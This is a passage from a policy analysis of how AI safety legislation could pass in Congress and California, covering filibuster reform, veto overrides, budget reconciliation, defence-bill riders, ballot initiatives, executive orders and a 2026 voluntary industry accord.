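More limited changes seem to have wider support among Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland proposed a "talking filibuster", which would require senators who oppose a bill to hold the floor and argue against it, according to Inquisitr's *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16* (2026). He also said reform was "not a day one issue". On December 1 he lost his challenge to Chuck Schumer for Senate Democratic leader. Another option is a carve-out, which would lower the threshold for one kind of bill, as President Biden wanted for voting rights.

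| Senate rule | Votes for an AI bill to pass | Votes to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Current filibuster | 60 | 67 |
| Talking filibuster | 60 to cut off opponents, or a majority once they stop talking | 67 |
| Carve-out for another subject | 60 | 67 |
| No filibuster | 51 | 67 |

How much a talking filibuster would help depends on how strongly opponents feel. A few senators with mild objections to a reporting bill might give up after a day or two. Forty-four Republicans who wanted to stop a liability law could take turns speaking for weeks, and the majority would lose time for everything else.

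No version of filibuster reform changes the last column of the table. Trump will have the veto until January 2029. A bill with the 67 votes to override him already has the 60 it needs for cloture, so abolishing the filibuster would not help it. Abolition would help only a bill that Trump was willing to sign but fewer than four Republican senators would support. There may be few such bills, since Republican senators have little reason to block a bill their own president wants.

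The change would, however, affect who has to take responsibility for stopping a bill. At present, 41 Republican senators can block an AI safety bill before it reaches Trump. Without the filibuster, Democratic majorities in both chambers could pass the bill and make him sign or veto it before the 2028 election. Tomasky (2026) argues in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, published in *The New Republic*, that a Democratic Senate under a Republican president is the right moment for reform. Democrats could not then be accused of changing the rules to rush their own programme into law.

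### What Trump might sign

Trump's public statements in September 2026 were mostly hostile to AI legislation. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. When a reporter asked on September 29 why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

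Later that day he and the executives signed a less absolute document. It said that each company was responsible for developing its technology safely, listed specific steps, and added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as Roll Call reported. One sentence in a joint document is weak evidence of what a president will sign, but it gives him a way to accept a law later without admitting he was wrong, as long as the law resembles what the companies have already agreed to.

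He was objecting to restrictions in general, so there is some doubt about how he would treat a particular bill. He would be most likely to sign one that turned the companies' voluntary steps into law and displaced state AI laws, as his March recommendations asked. He would probably veto a bill like Warner's, which creates a new regulator and leaves state laws in place. He should like the FRONTIER Act's national standard but may not like its compulsory audits, so that bill falls somewhere between the two.

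A specific veto threat would be better evidence than these general remarks, since presidents rarely bluffed in the years Gilmour studied. Trump's position could also change if an AI system caused a serious disaster. He would then have to defend the lack of a federal law, and a bill he had opposed might become the safer choice.

### When Congress finds two-thirds

Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, his December 2020 veto of the annual defence bill, which sets military policy and authorises military pay. He objected that the bill did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, and that it would rename bases that honoured Confederate officers. The House voted to override him 322–87 on December 28, and the Senate followed 81–13 on January 1, 2021. An override needs two-thirds of the members voting, so the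 House had 49 more votes than it needed and the Senate had 18 more.

Several things made that override unusually easy:

- Congress had passed a defence bill every year for about six decades, and members of both parties saw it as essential.
- Trump's main complaint was about something the bill left out, so Republicans could reject it without opposing him on defence.
- The bill had already passed both chambers with well over two-thirds.
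- Republican leaders in the Senate supported the bill and scheduled the vote.
- Trump had lost the election and had less than three weeks left in office.

Even so, many Republicans changed sides. In the House, 140 voted for the bill in early December but only 109 voted to override, a loss of 22 percent. At the same rate of loss, an AI bill would need about 15 Republican senators at first passage to keep 11 for the override. This is a rough guide from a single case, and the loss could easily be larger under a president with more time left in office.

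The House's failure to override two of Trump's vetoes in January 2026 supports that caution. The bills, on a water pipeline in Colorado and on land used by a Native American tribe in Florida, were minor and had passed Congress without recorded opposition. Republicans did not object to either bill, but Trump had three years left in office and could still greatly help or harm their careers.

Hawley and Cruz were among the seven Republican senators who voted to sustain Trump's veto of the defence bill in 2021. Hawley may be the Republican most likely to vote for a mandatory testing law, but his 2021 vote is a reason not to assume he would override Trump to pass one.

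Absences could help supporters a little. Only 94 senators voted in the 2021 override, so 63 votes were enough. If six Republicans stayed away in 2027 and all 56 Democrats voted to override, supporters would need seven Republicans instead of eleven. A senator who likes the bill but fears the president may find it easier to miss the vote than to defy him.

An AI safety bill would have few of the defence bill's advantages. It would be new, Trump would probably object to its main purpose, and he will not be about to leave office until the end of 2028. An override looks realistic only if a serious incident occurs, if his influence over Republicans falls sharply, or if the AI provisions are part of a larger bill that Congress feels it has to pass.

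### Whether the filibuster helps or harms AI safety

The best argument against the filibuster for AI bills is that it slows Congress down. Each month of delay leaves the country without binding national rules while the technology keeps changing. Lawmakers who agree that Congress should act can spend a year on competing drafts without passing any of them. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. If the Senate had returned, 41 senators could still have blocked a legislative response.

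Defenders say the rule produces compromise. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, argues that it leads to more bipartisan laws, according to Phillips. A safety law that both parties supported would be less likely to disappear after the next election, and companies could plan around it. Events in 2026 only partly support this argument, because the need for 60 votes brought Cruz and Klobuchar together but did not get them to agree.

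The filibuster also limits what a narrow majority can do to the states. In 2026, Trump urged Republicans to abolish it so that they could pass a voter ID bill (Roll Call, *The not-so-secret filibuster society*, 2026), but they did not have the votes to abolish it. If they had, 53 Republicans could have tried to preempt state AI laws without any Democratic votes. Fetterman, who opposes abolition, warned more generally that Republicans could transform the country with a simple majority.

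This protection lasts only as long as the Senate majority chooses to keep the rule. A future Republican Senate could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes even if Democrats had kept it. Sarah Binder, an expert on Congress at the Brookings Institution, thinks its end may be only a matter of time, since the Senate has never restored it for nominations. Democrats who keep the filibuster to protect California's laws might therefore later lose both the rule and the laws.

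Abolishing the filibuster would offer supporters of a federal safety law little before 2029, because Trump could veto the law. After that, it could allow a small Senate majority to pass a strong law under a sympathetic president, but it could also allow 51 senators to remove the state laws that now provide most of the regulation if the president wanted preemption.

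## Legal routes that need different approvals

An ordinary federal AI bill needs the support of 60 senators and the president, and a California bill needs majorities in both houses and the support of the governor. Other legal routes need approval from different people, and both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have tried them. Most of these routes restrict what a measure can contain or how long it lasts.

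### Budget reconciliation

Reconciliation is a procedure for changing federal spending and taxes. The Senate limits debate on a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority can pass it and 41 senators can't block the vote with a filibuster, as they could with an ordinary bill. The House must still pass the bill, and the president can still veto it.

The Byrd rule keeps unrelated policy out of these bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that any senator can object to a provision. If the presiding officer agrees, that text is removed and the rest of the bill continues. Overcoming a valid objection takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, who is nonpartisan, advises the presiding officer on procedure and reviews most of the text beforehand.

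A provision has to pass six tests, and two of them matter most for AI:

- It must change federal spending or revenue, or be a necessary condition of such a change.
- Its effect on the budget must not be "merely incidental" to its effect on policy.

In 2015 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that Americans have health insurance and a similar requirement for employers. Repealing both would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that the savings were incidental to a huge change in policy. The Senate then proposed cutting the tax penalty for being uninsured to zero, and she allowed that. In 2021 senators used the same test to keep a higher minimum wage out of a reconciliation bill.

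The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* points out that almost any serious policy has some effect on the budget, so a budget effect alone doesn't qualify a provision for reconciliation. A reconciliation bill could probably fund a federal office to test frontier models, or tax the computing used to train them, but it probably couldn't require developers to publish safety plans or forbid them to release a dangerous model. Adding a tax penalty for developers who skip audits might not help, because the parliamentarian had also agreed that the original insurance requirement, which had such a penalty, did not belong in reconciliation.

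Laws passed through reconciliation can be permanent, but provisions that would add to the deficit in later years often have an expiry date. A later majority can also use reconciliation to undo these laws.

### How the moratorium on state AI laws lost 99–1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The Byrd rule doesn't apply in the House, but it would have blocked the ban in the Senate because a plain ban neither spends nor raises money. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a grant condition. States could share in a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they stopped regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

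The rewrite would have made the moratorium much weaker if states had risked losing only the $500 million fund. That averages $10 million a state, which a state like California could have turned down to keep its laws. But the fund was part of BEAD, a federal broadband programme worth $42.45 billion, and the wording seemed to put all of that at risk, an average of about $849 million a state. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that a court would most likely read it that way.

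The parliamentarian first cleared the text in late June, helped by the small estimated budget effects of parts of it and a further $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts (Axios, 2025). A few days later she reopened her review because of the doubt about the $42 billion. She approved the provision again on condition that it applied only to the new $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Arnold and Bullock saw a second problem in that AI companies might have been able to sue to stop states from enforcing their laws. A right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe as a condition of a grant to a state.

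After the second ruling, Cruz declared the issue "settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The procedural question was settled, but he still needed the votes to keep the provision. Any senator could propose an amendment to remove it, and a simple majority could pass the amendment. Axios (2025) calculated that if all 47 Democrats voted for removal, they would need four Republicans to join them. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already opposed the provision publicly.

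Cruz tried to win back Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including those protecting children and artists. On the public count, her support would have left opponents one Republican short. Cruz said President Trump called it "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Critics noted that even exempted laws might have failed if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

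Meanwhile, conservative opposition had been growing. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the provision. The Associated Press reported that the activist Mike Davis urged podcast listeners to call their senators and texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral. On the night of June 30, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

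The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios (2025). The result was 99–1. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against removal.

Support for a moratorium may have been close to half the Senate, even though 99 senators voted against the provision. Once Blackburn changed sides, it was probably going to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded vote against their own governors. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier.

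Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Under reconciliation, Cruz needed only 50 votes plus the vice president's, instead of 60. Republicans held 53 seats, but too few senators supported the moratorium to reach even that lower threshold.

Republicans will lose the ability to use reconciliation in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats could then use it to pass a bill that funds AI testing without any Republican votes, but they would still need Trump's signature.

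### The annual defence bill

Members who can't pass a bill on its own often try to attach it to one that Congress feels it has to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The NDAA needs the same approvals as any other bill, including 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. But someone who would vote against a separate AI bill may accept it as part of the NDAA to avoid losing the defence bill.

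On the earlier scale of strictness, a member whose ideal is 2 will accept a separate AI bill as strict as 4. If passing the defence bill is worth 3 points to that member, they will accept an attached AI provision as strict as 7. This holds only if members must choose between the whole package and nothing. Opponents of the AI provision can also threaten to hold up the defence bill, and leaders can usually settle the dispute by dropping the provision.

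The chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees, along with party leaders, mainly decide what goes into the final text of the defense authorization act. They can leave a provision out without a recorded vote on it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was addressed to those four committee leaders.

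Supporters of preemption tried this route less than five months after the 99–1 vote. According to Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports emerged on November 17, 2025 that House Republican leaders were considering using the defence bill to override state AI laws, and Trump backed the idea the next day. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described it as a second attempt at the policy that had failed in the summer. The final bill, published in December, did not include preemption.

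Negotiators also dropped a restriction on chip exports from the same bill. The Senate's version had contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their most advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Both proposals had powerful backers, but each also had opponents who could plausibly hold up the bill.

In 2026 chip controls were in dispute again. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defence bill. A month later Congress had still not finished the bill. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that attaching export controls would harm the American AI chip industry. An AI provision in the final bill lasts as long as any other law,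 and the president can stop it only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

### California ballot initiatives

California's voters can pass a law by initiative without the legislature's approval, and the governor cannot veto it. Sponsors need signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor (546,651 for the November 2026 ballot), or 8 percent (874,641) to amend the state constitution. They have 180 days to collect them. The initiative becomes law if a majority of those voting on it vote yes.

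An initiative can cover almost anything an ordinary law can, including safety plans, audits and liability, as long as it sticks to one subject, though federal law can still displace it. It is also unusually hard to change, because the legislature can't amend it without voter approval unless its text allows that. This protects a safety law from lobbying, but it could also keep a bad definition of a frontier model in place for years. Sponsors can reduce the problem by letting the legislature make changes that further the law's purpose.

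The AI ballot initiatives so far have mostly been about children. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill restricting children's use of companion chatbots, and its sponsor, Common Sense Media, responded by filing an initiative. OpenAI filed a rival one in December. The two organisations combined their proposals in January 2026, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign. They then put the measure aside to seek a law through the legislature, so it never reached voters. No initiative on catastrophic risks from frontier AI has reached voters either.

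An initiative's sponsor can gain by withdrawing it. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had enough signatures for an initiative on consumer privacy. Technology companies disliked the proposal, and disliked even more the prospect of a law the legislature couldn't easily amend. Mactaggart withdrew the initiative after legislators unanimously passed a privacy bill, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on the last day for withdrawal. Two years later Mactaggart put a stronger version on the ballot, and 56 percent of voters approved it.

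Companies can use ballot initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a state employment law that Newsom had signed. It passed with 59 percent of the vote, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it. AI developers could afford a similar campaign to replace SB 53 with weaker rules.

Initiatives are also slow. The next regular election for them is in November 2028, and a measure has to qualify by the end of June that year. Becerra could sign an ordinary bill in 2027, and it would take effect almost a year before an initiative could.

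### When California demands two-thirds at passage

Some California bills need a larger majority than usual to reach the governor. An urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, needs 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047's final votes were 30 in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, so with the same support it would have fallen six Assembly votes short as an urgency bill.

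The state constitution also requires a two-thirds vote for any change in the law that makes any taxpayer pay a higher tax, even if others pay less. A tax on AI developers to fund a public computing cluster would therefore need 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. But charges that cover only the reasonable cost of licences, inspections or audits don't count as taxes, and neither do fines for breaking the law. A simple majority could therefore make frontier developers pay for their own regulator, as long as the fee didn't raise money for anything else.

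An initiative avoids this requirement, since a simple majority of voters can approve a state tax. In 2012, Brown could not get enough Republican votes in the legislature for a tax increase, so he took it to the voters as Proposition 30, which passed with 55 percent.

A sponsor can avoid either two-thirds rule, and so need fewer votes, by dropping the urgency clause or by funding a regulator with fees. Neither change affects the duties on developers, though without the urgency clause the law would take effect later.

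### Executive orders

A president can direct the government by executive order without Congress, but only under powers that the Constitution or existing laws provide. An order can set how agencies test AI, which systems they buy and which legal cases they bring. It can put new duties on private companies only if an existing law allows it.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report the training of very large models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

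Trump's own order against state AI laws came on December 11, 2025, a few days after preemption had failed to get into the defence bill. It gave several parts of the government work to do:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from those states.
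- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for ways to displace state rules under their existing powers.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, which led to the recommendations of March 2026.

The second item closely resembles the condition that the Senate had removed in July, and it uses money from the same broadband programme. That makes it easier to challenge, because a state could argue that Congress controls the terms of federal grants and had refused to add this one.

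The order worried officials in California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But a president can't repeal a state law. California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order, Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. The order may have discouraged legislators in states that depend more on federal money or are friendlier to Trump, though it is hard to tell which bills they would otherwise have passed.

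Governors face the same limits. Newsom's 2026 orders could make state agencies study a shutdown power, but only the legislature could create one.

### The White House accord of September 2026

A voluntary agreement needs no legal authority. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord on what his administration calls "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the audits are to be both internal and external.

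Under the accord, six companies promised, without a vote, the external audits that legislators in California and New York had dropped. This was possible partly because the accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

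In an agreement like this, each company can veto its own duties. It can refuse to sign, as a developer outside the six might, or sign and later leave. The companies most likely to do either are the ones whose safety practices need the most attention. A company that broke its promise would lose some public trust and perhaps the president's goodwill, whereas under SB 53 the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

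The accord could make a federal law more or less likely. Companies that have promised audits have less reason to oppose a law requiring them, and may want one that binds their competitors. But senators who want to avoid the subject can now say that the industry is dealing with it. The first audit results, if anyone publishes them, will probably determine which argument is more convincing.

### The routes compared

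| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Whose it avoids | What it can contain | How long it lasts | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget reconciliation | Simple majorities in both chambers, and the president | 41 senators who could filibuster | Spending, taxes and their necessary conditions | Until a later majority changes it, or an expiry date | Senate removed the moratorium on state laws, 99–1 |
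| Defence bill | 60 senators, a House majority, the negotiators and the president | Nobody, but refusing costs more | Almost anything the negotiators accept | As long as any other law | No preemption or GAIN AI Act in 2025; chip controls in dispute in November 2026 |
| California initiative | Enough signatures, then a majority of voters | Legislature and governor | One subject, within federal law | Hard for legislators to amend | Sponsors set aside a child safety measure in 2026 |
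| Federal executive order | The president | Congress | Instructions to agencies under existing law | Until a president revokes it or a court blocks it | Biden's reporting duty lasted under 15 months; Trump's order did not stop new state laws |
| Voluntary accord | The president and each company | Congress | Anything the companies accept | As long as each company chooses | Six companies signed in September 2026 |

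### Avoiding a veto player or persuading one

The best reason to avoid a veto player is that some can't be persuaded. Supporters of a strict federal law could spend two years changing their bill to satisfy Trump and still have it vetoed. A veto player may also disagree with most voters, as 41 senators from small states can, and in either case more bargaining mainly causes delay.

Another route can help even if no one completes it, as Mactaggart's privacy initiative did. Suppose a governor's ideal policy is at 2, the status quo is at 0, and sponsors who want 6 have an initiative at 6 with an even chance of passing. Without the initiative, the governor would sign bills up to 4. With it, a veto leaves policy 4 points from the governor's ideal half the time and 2 points the other half, or 3 on average, so the governor will now sign a bill at 5. Sponsors should accept that bill because it leaves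 them 1 point short, while the initiative would leave them 3 points short on average.

But most of these routes replace one obstacle with another. Cruz avoided the filibuster and then lost to members of his own party. Trump's order avoided Congress but relied on courts and agencies to do what a preemption law would have done directly. Persuading a governor or president can also help after a bill is signed, since they appoint the people who carry out the law. A governor who opposed a successful ballot initiative could leave the new regulator short of staff.

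Opponents of AI safety laws can use the same routes. Reconciliation has so far come closer to removing state AI laws than to creating federal ones, and Proposition 22 shows that well-funded companies can pass an initiative. If supporters of a safety law bypass the governor with an initiative in 2028, they may have to defend it against a rival measure in 2030.

Federal bills would still need Trump's agreement before 2029 under any of these routes, though using a defence bill would make a veto politically harder for him. The initiative route in California is more useful, mainly as a fallback. Becerra has promised to act on audits and shutdown powers, so supporters have good reason to bargain with him first. If he refuses a bill in the autumn of 2027, they would have about nine months to write an initiative, raise the money and collect the signatures.
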